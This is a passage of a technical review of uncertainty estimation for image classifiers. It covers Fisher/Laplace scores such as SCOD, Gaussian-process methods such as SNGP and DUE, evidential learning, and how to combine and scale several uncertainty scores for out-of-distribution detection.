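Sharma, Azizan and Pavone (2021), in *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, propose a score called SCOD that uses both the Fisher matrix of the test image and the covariance from the training data. It is the expected change in the prediction, measured by KL divergence, when one draws the weights from the Laplace posterior. Apart from constant factors, it equals

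$$\text{Tr}\bigl(F(x)\,\Sigma\bigr) = \frac{1}{\tau}\Bigl[\text{Tr}\,F(x) - \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \tau}\, v_i^\top F(x)\, v_i\Bigr]$$

where $v_i$ and $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the summed training matrix. An eigenvector is a direction in the space of weights, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly the training data determine the weights along it. The formula starts with the Fisher trace and subtracts the part in directions that the data determine well.

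Because $F(x)$ contains the softmax factor, the SCOD score still shrinks as the network becomes more confident. If the variance of the logit gap is 50.1, as it is for the unfamiliar image above, the score is about 12.5 at a top probability of 0.5, 0.5 at 0.99 and 0.005 at 0.9999. SCOD is therefore less independent of MSP than one might expect from its use of the training data.

*Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score* (Miani, Beretta and Hauberg, 2024) avoids this shrinkage by using the Jacobian of the test image without the softmax factor. Its covariance is zero in the directions that affect the training predictions and has the same nonzero value in all others.

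### Making the matrix affordable

The full Fisher information matrix is too large to store or invert for most networks. Feng (2019) explains in *Uncertainty-Based Improvement of a Visual Classification System* that storage grows with the square of the number of weights, and the computation needed to invert the matrix grows with the cube. The network that Sharma and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 has 6,956,426 weights, so its full matrix would have about 48 trillion entries and need 194 terabytes at 32-bit precision.

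The cheaper forms keep different parts of the matrix. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 100 outputs, and therefore 100,000 weights, they compare as follows:

| Form | Numbers stored | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 10 billion | Nothing within the layer |
| Diagonal | 100,000 | All links between weights |
| Kronecker-factored | 1.01 million | Links between the input and output parts |
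| Low-rank, 50 directions | 5 million | The less influential directions |

The diagonal form can miss unfamiliar combinations of familiar features. If two features are always equal in training, the data determine the sum of their weights but not the difference. An image in which the features have opposite signs should therefore receive a high variance, but the diagonal form gives it the same variance as an ordinary image because each feature is familiar on its own.

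The Kronecker-factored form approximates a layer's Fisher matrix with two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 100 outputs, these are 1,000 × 1,000 and 100 × 100. This approximation preserves many of the interactions between weights within the layer, but the usual version ignores interactions between layers.

The last-layer form treats all earlier weights as fixed. A last layer with 512 features and ten classes has 5,120 weights, so even its full matrix has only about 26 million entries. A Gaussian-process output layer reuses this matrix. The last-layer form cannot represent uncertainty about the features themselves, so if the earlier layers give a screwdriver the same feature vector as a cat, the two images get the same variance. Malmström and colleagues limit the calculation to the later layers and, to compensate,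 suggest multiplying the covariance by a constant fitted on validation data.

Low-rank forms rely on most eigenvalues being close to zero. The rank of the training matrix cannot exceed the number of training images times the number of classes. Sharma and colleagues used 5,000 images and five classes for their CIFAR-10 test, so the data could constrain at most 25,000 of the nearly seven million directions. Keeping only the leading eigenvectors always overestimates the uncertainty, because the formula subtracts too little.

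The Lanczos algorithm can find these eigenvectors without building the matrix, because it needs only the matrix's products with individual vectors. SCOD instead uses sketching, which multiplies each training image's contribution to the matrix by a fixed set of random vectors and adds up the results in a single pass over the data. This sum, called a sketch, is far smaller than the matrix, but the matrix's leading directions can be recovered from it with high probability. SCOD must still store every eigenvector at full length, and memory limited it to 12 directions on the CIFAR-10 network.

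Miani and colleagues use the Lanczos algorithm and compress its vectors as they compute them, so memory grows only logarithmically with the number of weights. The compression adds some error but lets them store more directions in the same amount of memory. They report that the method consistently outperforms existing ones when memory is scarce.

### Results on images

Sharma and colleagues tested whether SCOD could distinguish familiar images from OOD ones. They trained small networks on handwritten digits, using either two digits or five, and tested them on the remaining digits and on pictures of clothing. For CIFAR-10, they took a network already trained on all ten classes, kept its outputs for five of them, and drew the OOD images from TinyImageNet, a set of scaled-down ImageNet photographs. The table also gives the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), another ranking measure:

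| Score | Two digits, AUROC | Five digits, AUROC | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-10, AUPR | CIFAR-10, time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of one ordinary prediction | 0.972 | 0.958 | 0.922 | 0.917 | 11 ms |
| SCOD, all layers | 0.983 | 0.963 | 0.908 | 0.864 | 141 ms |
| SCOD, last layers | 0.985 | 0.964 | 0.932 | 0.905 | 57 ms |
| Kronecker-factored Laplace | 0.972 | 0.957 | 0.920 | 0.915 | 840 ms |

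SCOD has a small advantage on digits. On CIFAR-10, it beats entropy on AUROC only when restricted to the last 15% of the layers, and even then it has a lower AUPR and takes five times as long. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the early layers contain generic features that suit most natural images, so the curvature of those layers is a poor guide to whether an image is unfamiliar. Restricting the layers also let them keep 30 directions instead of 12.

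The best choice of layers depended on the OOD images. The last linear layer alone worked best for the five held-out CIFAR-10 classes, while using more layers, but not the whole network, worked best for house numbers and TinyImageNet. Choosing the layers well may therefore require knowing roughly what kind of shift to expect.

SCOD's advantage was much larger in regression, where an ordinary network gives no uncertainty estimate. On a network that estimated the rotation of a digit, the last-layer version had an AUROC of 0.952, compared with 0.788 for an ensemble of five networks. The paper's only test of whether the score is higher where the network makes errors was also in regression, on a network that locates an aircraft on a runway. Its classification results don't show whether SCOD ranks wrong answers better than entropy does. Sharma and colleagues suggest connecting SCOD with output uncertainty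 in future work because entropy performs so well in classification.

The Kronecker-factored Laplace method gave nearly the same results as entropy, probably because of how the researchers tuned it. The method drew 30 sets of weights from the Gaussian and took the entropy of the average prediction. To keep the classifiers accurate, the researchers often had to regularise the Gaussian so strongly that the sampled weights stayed very close to the trained ones.

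*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (Miani, 2026) offers an explanation for this difficulty. The Gaussian allows large weight changes in directions that leave the training predictions unchanged to first order. A linearised network replaces the outputs with a straight-line approximation in the weights, so moving any distance in such a direction leaves those predictions unchanged. In the real network this holds only for small steps, so weights drawn from the Gaussian can misclassify even the training images. The formula $J\Sigma J^\top$ avoids the problem because it uses the linearised network.

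In the experiments, Miani therefore linearises the trained network and gives equal variance to all directions that leave the training predictions unchanged and none to the others. The thesis reports better calibration than several established methods under a limited memory budget, and state-of-the-art OOD detection for large models. In this version, the scale of the prior affects the size of the score, which matters for calibration, but not the ranking.

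Other evidence for Laplace methods is more modest. *laplax* (2025), a software library for these methods, reports that they perform comparably to other methods on a benchmark for separating types of uncertainty. Feng found that both dropout and a scalable Laplace approximation improved the uncertainty estimates of ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on a problem with 51 object classes.

### Fisher information in the training loss

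*Uncertainty Estimation by Fisher Information-based Evidential Deep Learning* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses a Fisher information matrix for the network's outputs, instead of its weights, to change how the network trains. The matrix plays no direct part in scoring a test image.

In evidential deep learning, the network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence $e_k$ for each of $K$ classes. These amounts set the parameters $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$ of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of class probabilities. The predicted probability of class $k$ is $\alpha_k/\alpha_0$, where $\alpha_0$ is the sum of the parameters, and the uncertainty is $K/\alpha_0$. With three classes, the parameters (8, 1, 1) and (80, 10, 10) both predict (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), but the uncertainty is 0.3 for the first and 0.03 for the second.

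The standard training loss penalises the squared error for every class equally. If an image contains both a dog and a cat but its label is "dog", this loss discourages the network from reporting evidence for the cat. Deng and colleagues instead weight each class's error by $\psi^{(1)}(\alpha_k)$, the trigamma function, which appears on the diagonal of the Dirichlet distribution's Fisher matrix:

$$\mathcal{I}(\alpha) = \text{diag}\bigl(\psi^{(1)}(\alpha_1), \dots, \psi^{(1)}(\alpha_K)\bigr) - \psi^{(1)}(\alpha_0)\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

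The trigamma function falls as evidence grows. It is 1.64 for a class with no evidence and 0.13 for a class with evidence of 7. An error on the second class therefore counts about a twelfth as much, so the network can keep its evidence for the cat. Another term in the loss, based on the determinant of the same matrix, discourages excessive evidence overall.

On CIFAR-10, the new loss raised accuracy from 83.6% to 89.2%. It also raised the AUPR for separating correct from incorrect predictions, with correct predictions as the positive class, from 97.9% to 98.7%. AUPR depends on how common the positive class is, so the higher accuracy alone would have raised the AUPR of a random score by more than five points. These figures therefore don't show that the ranking improved.

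The gains in OOD detection are more convincing. With house numbers as the OOD images, AUPR rose from 78.9% to 83.3%, although results varied by two to four points between training runs. The largest gains came when the network had few labelled examples. With five mini-ImageNet classes and five training images per class, AUPR for detecting photographs from a separate bird dataset rose from 76.5% to 82.5%.

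In the same few-image test, AUPR for separating right from wrong predictions rose only from 93.9% to 94.1%. The weighted error without the determinant term reached 94.4% but was slightly worse at detecting the birds, with 81.8%. Deng and colleagues also cite the objection that the standard evidential learning loss does not favour faithful estimates of epistemic uncertainty, because the amount of evidence depends on a regularisation setting.

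## Gaussian-process variance as an uncertainty estimate

Gaussian-process variance is higher for images that are less similar to the training images. A Gaussian process starts from a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are, whereas dropout and Fisher information start from the network's weights.

A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions, and this rule is its covariance function, also called the kernel. A common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

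$$k(x, x') = \exp\bigl(-\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - x'\|^2\bigr)$$

which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Before any training, the function's value at every input has a mean of zero and a variance of $k(x,x)$, here 1. Each training point then narrows the distribution around itself.

### The variance formula

Let $K$ be the matrix of similarities between all pairs of training points, $\mathbf{k}$ the list of similarities between a new input and each training point, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise in the training values. The variance at the new input after training is

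$$\text{var}(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}$$

The first term is the prior variance, and the second is the part that the training data remove. With one training point and a noise variance of 0.1, the formula reduces to $1 - s^2/1.1$, where $s$ is the similarity to that point. If the same point appears in the training data a very large number of times, the variance approaches $1 - s^2$:

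| Distance | Similarity | Variance, one training point | Variance, very many copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.46 | 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 1.18 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 2.15 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 10 | about 0 | 1 | 1 |

As with the Laplace variance, more data of the same kind reduce the uncertainty nearby and leave it almost unchanged far away.

The variance stops rising once an image's similarity to the training images is close to zero, so it can't distinguish an unfamiliar image from an even stranger one. It also doesn't depend on the labels as long as the kernel is fixed. If annotators had labelled half of a group of near-identical images "cat" and the other half "dog", the variance would be just as low as if they had all agreed. The variance therefore doesn't measure ambiguity, and on its own it would miss errors on familiar images that are hard to classify.

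*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal reason to measure an image's distance from the training data. It derives the prediction with the smallest worst-case expected loss when nothing is known about the labels of unfamiliar images. This prediction averages the classifier's probabilities with equal probabilities for every class, weighted by how likely the image is to be familiar. If a ten-class classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.99, but there is only a 30% chance that the image is familiar, the best probability for "cat" is 0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.1, or about 0.37. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this is conservative. For example, a pickup truck is unfamiliar to a classifier trained only on other kinds of truck, but "truck" is still a better guess than "frog".

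### Why the kernel needs features

Raw pixels make a poor input for the kernel. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If two copies of a photograph differ in brightness by 0.1 at every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, their squared distance is 30.7 and their RBF similarity is about 0.0000002. The process would treat the brighter copy as completely new. Dividing all distances by a large constant would fix this, but photographs of different animals against similar backgrounds could then count as nearly identical.

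Deep kernel learning instead applies the kernel to a network's features, usually training the network and the Gaussian process together. *Robustness analysis of Gaussian process convolutional neural network with uncertainty quantification* (Javed, Mihaylova and Bouaynaya, 2022) takes the features from a network with only two convolutional layers, and reports that the combined model is more reliable than dropout and needs less computation. Training also replaces images with close neighbours to make the classifier tolerate noise, so the improvement may not come from the Gaussian process alone.

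The variance formula also takes a lot of computation. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, $K$ has 2.5 billion entries, and the time to invert it grows with the cube of the number of images. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) reduces this computation with inducing points, a small set of artificial inputs that stand in for the training data. Its method, Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation (DUE), starts these points at the centres of clusters in the feature space. Training then moves them to minimise the KL divergence between the Gaussian process based on these points and the full one.

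Ten inducing points were enough for CIFAR-10, probably because a trained network groups its features by class. One pass through the training data took 107 seconds, compared with 103 for an ordinary network.

### Feature collapse

A classifier can discard information that does not help separate its training classes. A network trained on cats and dogs may therefore give a screwdriver almost the same features as a cat. This is called feature collapse. The kernel similarity is then high, so the variance stays low even though the image is unfamiliar.

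Van Amersfoort and colleagues show that deep kernel learning encourages the network to move the features of different images together. Its training objective rewards a good fit to the labels and penalises complexity. Once the fit can hardly improve, training can improve the objective mainly by lowering the complexity penalty, which depends on the logarithm of the determinant of the kernel matrix. Ignoring noise, the determinant for two images with similarity $s$ is $1 - s^2$. It is 1 for unrelated images, 0.19 at a similarity of 0.9 and 0 for identical features, so moving features together can lower the penalty.

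In their two-dimensional illustration, the training data form two clusters. An unconstrained network maps the whole plane onto a single line and places a point far from both clusters on top of one of the classes.

The usual remedy is to make the network roughly preserve distances. For constants $L_1$ and $L_2$ above zero, its features $h$ should satisfy

$$L_1\, d(x, x') \le \|h(x) - h(x')\| \le L_2\, d(x, x')$$

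where $d$ is a distance between images. The lower limit keeps different images apart, and the upper limit prevents a small change in the image from causing a large change in the features.

Residual networks can approximately preserve distances between inputs with little computation. Each block adds a correction $g(x)$ to its input, so its output is $x + g(x)$. If $g$ never changes by more than $\alpha$ times the change in its input, and $\alpha$ is below 1, the block can't shrink any distance to less than $1 - \alpha$ of its original size. Spectral normalisation keeps $g$ within such a limit. During training, it repeatedly estimates each weight matrix's spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, and scales the matrix down if the norm exceeds a chosen bound $c$.

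Spectral normalisation discourages feature collapse but doesn't rule it out, because its guarantee is weak in practice. With $\alpha = 0.5$, ten blocks could shrink a distance to a thousandth of its size. The argument gives no lower limit on distances when $c$ is above 1, and van Amersfoort and colleagues set it to 3, the lowest value that did not noticeably reduce accuracy. Layers that reduce the image's resolution can also map different images to the same features. Liu and colleagues consider it impossible, and probably undesirable, to preserve distances exactly, since a classifier has to compress its input. Preserving pixel distances too faithfully would also bring back the problem that the features were meant to solve.

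### SNGP

The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) combines this constraint with a different approximation to the Gaussian process. Liu and colleagues replace the classifier's last layer with the following steps:

1. Multiply the features $h$ by a fixed matrix $W$ of random normal numbers and add random offsets $b$ between 0 and $2\pi$.
2. Take the cosine of each result and rescale it. This gives $D$ random Fourier features, $\phi = \sqrt{2a/D}\,\cos(Wh + b)$, where $a$ is the prior variance of the function.
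3. Compute each logit as a weighted sum of these features, $\phi^\top\beta_k$, with learned weights $\beta_k$.

The cosines work because the dot product of two feature vectors, averaged over the random numbers, equals the RBF kernel times $a$. With enough features, an ordinary linear layer therefore behaves like a Gaussian process. Liu and colleagues use 1,024 features, so the matrix to invert has about a million entries regardless of the number of training images.

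The Laplace approximation then gives the covariance $\Sigma$ of the weights. Training proceeds as usual, and computing $\Sigma$ requires only one extra sum over the training images in the final epoch. For a new image, the variance of a logit is $\phi^\top\Sigma\,\phi$, which can be computed in a single pass through the network.

SNGP uses this variance to soften its probabilities:

$$p = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{z}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\text{var}(x)}}\right), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\pi}{8}$$

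The logits 5, 2 and 1 for cat, dog and horse give an MSP of 0.936 without adjustment. A variance of 1 lowers the MSP to 0.90, a variance of 10 to 0.70 and a variance of 50 to 0.52. The prior variance $a$ therefore determines how much unfamiliarity can reduce the confidence. Liu and colleagues fit $a$ on a small set of held-out images. They found that it affects calibration, much as a temperature does, but has little effect on OOD detection.

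The formula already combines the logits and the variance by a fixed non-linear rule, so adding the variance to SNGP's MSP in a weighted sum would count it twice. Combining the variance with the MSP of the unadjusted logits would test what the variance contributes.

The random features also prevent a problem that Hein and colleagues found in ReLU networks, whose confidence keeps rising as an image moves away from the training data. The features are cosines, which lie between −1 and 1, so the logits are bounded.

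SNGP's drawback is that its fixed number of random features can represent only a limited range of functions. Van Amersfoort and colleagues fitted a one-dimensional curve whose training data had a gap in the middle. With 1,000 training points, SNGP's output layer was very uncertain inside the gap. With a million, its uncertainty there was indistinguishable from that near the data, because the data had determined almost every combination of its weights. DUE's uncertainty in the gap was about the same for both training sets. This was a regression problem, but a classifier's variance may shrink more slowly because images it already classifies confidently add little information.

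### The link to Fisher information

SNGP's variance and the last-layer Laplace variance come from the same formula. As in the derivation of the Fisher trace, the gradient for the last-layer weights of class $k$ is $(\mathbf{1}[y=k] - p_k)\,\phi$, now with the random Fourier features $\phi$ in place of the network's own. The label is $k$ with probability $p_k$, so in the Fisher information the bracket contributes an expected square of

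$$p_k(1-p_k)^2 + (1-p_k)\,p_k^2 = p_k(1-p_k)$$

Adding up the Fisher information of all the training images and including a prior precision $\tau$ gives

$$\Sigma_k^{-1} = \tau I + \sum_n p_{nk}(1 - p_{nk})\,\phi_n\phi_n^\top$$

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), which introduced SNGP, uses this matrix with $\tau = 1$ as its precision matrix, or inverse covariance. Unlike the full last-layer Laplace matrix, it is computed from random Fourier features instead of the network's own features, and it omits the terms that link the weights of different classes.

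Training images that SNGP classifies with near certainty therefore barely reduce its variance, a weakness that Malmström and colleagues describe for the Laplace variance. The $p(1-p)$ weighting also lets the labels affect the variance through the predictions, whereas they have no effect in the basic formula with a fixed kernel.

The choice of features can still make the two scores disagree. In the earlier cat-and-dog example, all the training images had features (10, 0) or (−10, 0), and the Laplace variance of the logit gap was 0.1 for a familiar image. An image with features (20, 0) is far from all of them, but its Laplace variance is only 0.4 because its direction is familiar. An RBF kernel gives it almost no similarity to any training image, so its variance under that kernel is the maximum.

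*Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig, 2025) groups SNGP and last-layer Laplace methods together as methods that output a Gaussian distribution over the logits. Combining Fisher-based and Gaussian-process variance from the same last layer may therefore provide less independent information than one would expect from their names.

### Results on images

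Liu and colleagues first tested SNGP on two-dimensional data, including two crescent-shaped classes. Dropout and an ensemble of ten networks were uncertain only near the boundary between the classes and remained confident about points far from all the data. With a Gaussian-process layer but no spectral normalisation, uncertainty still largely followed the boundary, whereas the uncertainty from full SNGP closely resembled that of an exact Gaussian process. The comparison may have put dropout at a disadvantage, because the dropout rate was only 0.01.

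On CIFAR-10, they used a Wide ResNet, a residual network with many features per layer, and averaged over ten training runs. For OOD detection, the score was the MSP, which for the Gaussian-process models already includes the variance:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 95.8% | 0.028 | 0.946 | 0.893 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 96.0% | 0.027 | 0.945 | 0.894 |
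| Gaussian-process layer only | 95.8% | 0.017 | 0.964 | 0.902 |
| SNGP | 95.7% | 0.017 | 0.960 | 0.902 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 95.7% | 0.013 | 0.934 | 0.903 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 96.4% | 0.011 | 0.947 | 0.914 |
| Ensemble of SNGP networks | 96.4% | 0.009 | 0.967 | 0.920 |

The Gaussian-process layer accounts for nearly all of the improvement over an ordinary network. Spectral normalisation, which helped a lot in two dimensions, adds no measurable improvement here. On ImageNet, SNGP reduced the calibration error of ResNet-50 from 0.032 to 0.013 at almost the same accuracy, and the Gaussian-process layer alone reduced it to 0.017.

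When trained on CIFAR-10, SNGP beat the ordinary ensemble on house numbers but not on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like the training images. When trained on CIFAR-100 instead, SNGP scored 0.846 against the ensemble's 0.812 on house numbers, and 0.798 against 0.814 on CIFAR-10. One would expect this pattern from a score based on distance.

The ensemble of SNGP networks had the best OOD results in the table, which suggests that disagreement between networks and distance from the data carry partly different information. This supports fusion only indirectly, because the method averages the predictions of several networks instead of combining separate scores from one network.

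The DUE results suggest a larger benefit from the constraint. Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested two earlier deep-kernel methods, using house numbers as the OOD images. Removing the constraint reduced the AUROC from 0.959 to 0.498 for one method and from 0.958 to 0.876 for the other. But the unconstrained versions also used a different network, VGG-19, which has no residual connections. This difference could explain much of the drop, and it may also explain why Liu and colleagues found so little benefit from adding spectral normalisation to a residual network.

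With the same kind of network for every method, and predictive entropy as the uncertainty score for those shown here, the DUE comparison gave these results on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, house numbers | Relative running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 96.2% | 0.932 | 1 |
| SNGP | 96.0% | 0.940 | 1 |
| DUE | 95.6% | 0.958 | 1 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 96.6% | 0.967 | 5 |

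SNGP's AUROC on this pair of datasets is 0.940 in the table and 0.960 in Liu and colleagues' results. This 0.020 gap is slightly larger than DUE's 0.018 lead over SNGP in the same table, so differences in training and scoring can matter as much as the choice of method. Liu and colleagues also tried the Dempster–Shafer score, which uses the overall size of the logits instead of the softmax probabilities. It raised SNGP's AUROC on house numbers to 0.984, a larger gain than SNGP had achieved over the ordinary network.

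These image tests measure calibration and OOD detection, not how well the variance ranks a classifier's errors. The closest evidence for DUE comes from a regression problem with about 750 patients, where the model predicts the effect of a treatment. Referring the most uncertain 10% of cases to an expert left an average error of 0.48, while referring a random 10% left 0.91.

### Recent comparisons

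SNGP is still used as a reference method. *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (2026) includes it as a "strong and scalable baseline", and the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) ranks it among the strongest methods that need only one network. According to the survey, SNGP matches an ensemble in calibration and OOD detection. That is somewhat generous, because on CIFAR-10 the ensemble had a lower calibration error and was better at detecting CIFAR-100 images.

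The survey also notes that SNGP, like a Laplace approximation around one trained network, misses the disagreement between networks trained from different random starts. Dropout applied to one trained network does not capture this disagreement well either, so adding dropout to Gaussian-process variance may still miss it.

*Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (2026) compares SNGP with dropout and an ordinary network. The researchers trained classifiers on images of white blood cells and amyloid plaques, then tested them on other datasets. SNGP gave out-of-distribution images higher entropy than the ordinary network did and separated them better from familiar ones.

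A broader benchmark in *probly*, a software library for uncertainty methods (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), compared many approaches on ImageNet with ResNet-50. An ordinary network was highly competitive at selective prediction (deciding which ordinary predictions to accept), but several methods, including ensembles, clearly beat it at detecting images from very different sources (far-OOD detection). This suggests that a distance score has more room to improve on MSP in far-OOD detection than in selective prediction.

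## The case for a weighted sum

Dropout, Fisher information and Gaussian-process variance tend to fail on different images. Dropout misses an unfamiliar object if every pass makes the same confident mistake. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) cites earlier evidence that dropout uncertainty can be arbitrarily low on out-of-distribution data. The Fisher trace is low whenever the prediction is confident. Gaussian-process variance can be high for an unfamiliar object but misses an ambiguous image of a familiar kind. A sum of the three should therefore miss fewer bad cases overall than any one of them.

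A small calculation shows how much adding the scores could help. Suppose the three scores are uncorrelated and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Three kinds of bad case are equally common, and each raises a different score by 2 while leaving the others unchanged. A single score then has an AUROC of 0.92 for the kind it detects and 0.5 for the other two, which averages 0.64. The sum has an AUROC of 0.79 for every kind. This is lower than the 0.92 of the best score for each kind, but the user doesn't know in advance which kind will occur. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.5, the sum's AUROC falls to 0.72, which is still better than 0.64.

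### Evidence that scores make different mistakes

Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues (2024), in *Combine and Conquer*, tested this argument on 14 OOD scores. They used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and eight sets of images from classes outside ImageNet. None of the scores came from dropout or a Gaussian process, but they included MSP and several measures of distance between features. These are some of the AUROCs, where the last row is the plain average of all 14 scores after conversion to ranks:

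| Score | All eight sets | Closest new classes | Scenes | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.835 | 0.755 | 0.859 | 0.830 |
| MaxCos (cosine similarity) | 0.884 | 0.696 | 0.897 | 0.984 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.835 | 0.782 | 0.813 | 0.827 |
| Average of 14 scores | 0.893 | 0.752 | 0.921 | 0.944 |

MaxCos was the best single score overall, and the average beat it on six of the eight sets. The lead was only 0.009 over all eight, but someone choosing a score beforehand would not have known to pick MaxCos. The average also avoided MaxCos's poor result on the closest new classes, although MSP alone did slightly better there.

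*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods* (Novello, Prudent and colleagues, 2024) compared 28 scores and found that some carried complementary information while others were redundant. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the best combination raised the AUROC from 0.933 to 0.968 on far-OOD images but only from 0.907 to 0.911 on near-OOD images. The near-OOD AUROC rose more for a classifier trained on 200 ImageNet classes, from 0.838 to 0.883. Using more than four scores helped negligibly and sometimes worsened the results.

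These combinations used votes and joint distributions instead of sums, and the researchers used other images from the same OOD datasets to choose which scores to combine. The results are therefore better evidence that scores complement one another than that adding them is the right way to combine them.

*OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) found a similar pattern outside image classification when it combined MSP with an OOD detector called SITN on EEG recordings. MSP improved accuracy on familiar data, only SITN protected effectively against OOD data, and using both gave the highest accuracy across the two types of data. The study calibrated MSP and set SITN's threshold separately, so it too supports using both kinds of information without showing that one should add them.

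Most of this evidence concerns OOD detection. A sum may help less with errors on familiar images, where adding a distance score made results worse in Gogulapati's experiment.

### Computing the score

The procedure needs a network with dropout layers and a Gaussian-process output layer. After training, one pass through the training images gives the covariance for the Gaussian process and, if the Fisher score is a Laplace variance, the Fisher matrix as well. For each new image, the steps are:

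1. Run the network once with dropout off to get the features. Compute the Gaussian-process variance and the Fisher score from them.
2. Run the network $T$ times with dropout on, and compute the mutual information or the variance of the predictions.
3. Put the three scores on a common scale, using constants computed on a held-out set.
4. Multiply each scaled score by its weight and add the results: $u = w_D z_D + w_F z_F + w_G z_G$. The weights are usually non-negative and add up to one.
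5. Convert $u$ into a probability that the prediction is right, using a logistic or isotonic map fitted on labelled held-out images.

If dropout acts only before the last layer, step 2 can reuse the features from step 1. Averaging over dropout passes can change the predicted label, so the system has to report either the averaged prediction or the prediction with dropout off. The final map should use held-out outcomes for whichever prediction the system reports.

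The scaling constants should not come from the training images. The network has already fitted those images, and the Gaussian-process variance is lowest near them, so an ordinary new image would look unusually uncertain by comparison.

### Scaling skewed scores

With ten classes, mutual information cannot exceed 2.3, whereas the Fisher trace in the earlier example reached 50, so the trace would dominate an unscaled sum.

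A z-score subtracts the mean of the held-out scores and divides by their standard deviation. Min-max scaling subtracts the smallest held-out score and divides by the range. A quantile rank is the share of held-out scores that are no larger than the new one. For continuous scores on familiar images, ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the shape of the original distribution. *Boosting Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multiple Pre-trained Models* (2022) derives this property for the equivalent p-values.

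The choice matters most when the scores are skewed, as variances often are. Suppose ten held-out images have variances of 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.09 and 0.70. Their mean is 0.10 and their standard deviation is 0.20, both largely because of one image. Four new images would get these values:

| Raw variance | z-score | Min-max | Quantile rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.40 | 0.01 | 0.4 |
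| 0.09 | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.9 |
| 0.70 | 2.98 | 1 | 1 |
| 7.00 | 34.3 | 10.1 | 1 |

The image with a variance of 0.09 is more uncertain than eight of the ten held-out images, but its z-score is slightly below average and its min-max value is close to the bottom of the range. Only its rank shows that it is unusual. But ranks lose information at the top, where variances of 0.70 and 7.00 get the same value. A z-score keeps that difference, but one extreme score could then overwhelm the other two.

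*An Integrated Soft Computing Approach to a Multi-biometric Security Model* (2018), a study on combining scores from systems such as fingerprint and face matchers, describes min-max scaling as sensitive to outliers and z-scores as less so. Another option is to subtract the median and divide by the median absolute deviation, the typical distance from the median. Outliers hardly affect either value, but the study notes that this method performs worse than z-scores when the scores are not normally distributed. In the example above, the median method would turn a variance of 0.09 into 4 and a variance of 0.70 into about 45.

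Dadalto and colleagues argue for ranks because z-scores correct only the mean and spread of a distribution, not its skewness. Yet in their tests the choice of scaling made little difference to the plain average, which had an AUROC of 0.891 with min-max scaling and 0.893 with either z-scores or ranks. Scaling may matter more with only three scores, because a badly scaled one then makes up a third of an equally weighted sum instead of a fourteenth.

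### Three images

An invented example shows what the weights do. The z-scores below are for a clear photograph of a cat, a blurred animal, and an object from an unseen class that the network confidently classifies as a cat. The Fisher score is the trace.

| Image | Dropout | Fisher | Gaussian process | Equal weights | Weights 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.63 | −0.65 | −0.5 |
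| Blurred animal | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.83 | 2.45 | 3.0 |
| Unseen object | −0.4 | −1.2 | 4.0 | 0.80 | −0.20 | 4.0 |

Suppose the system rejects any image with a sum above 0. With equal weights, it correctly accepts the cat and rejects the other two. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it accepts the unseen object, because the low dropout and Fisher scores outweigh the Gaussian-process variance. If dropout keeps twice the weight of Fisher, the system rejects this object only if the Gaussian process has a weight above one seventh. A Gaussian-process weight fitted only on familiar images could easily be lower, because a score that detects unfamiliar images does little to improve the fit on familiar ones.

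Scaling can have the same effect as poorly chosen weights. If the held-out scores are normally distributed, the unseen object's z-scores correspond to ranks of 0.34, 0.12 and 1.00. These average 0.49, so even with equal weights the object looks like an average familiar image. Ranks limit the effect of extreme scores on the sum, but here the extreme score is the only useful evidence.

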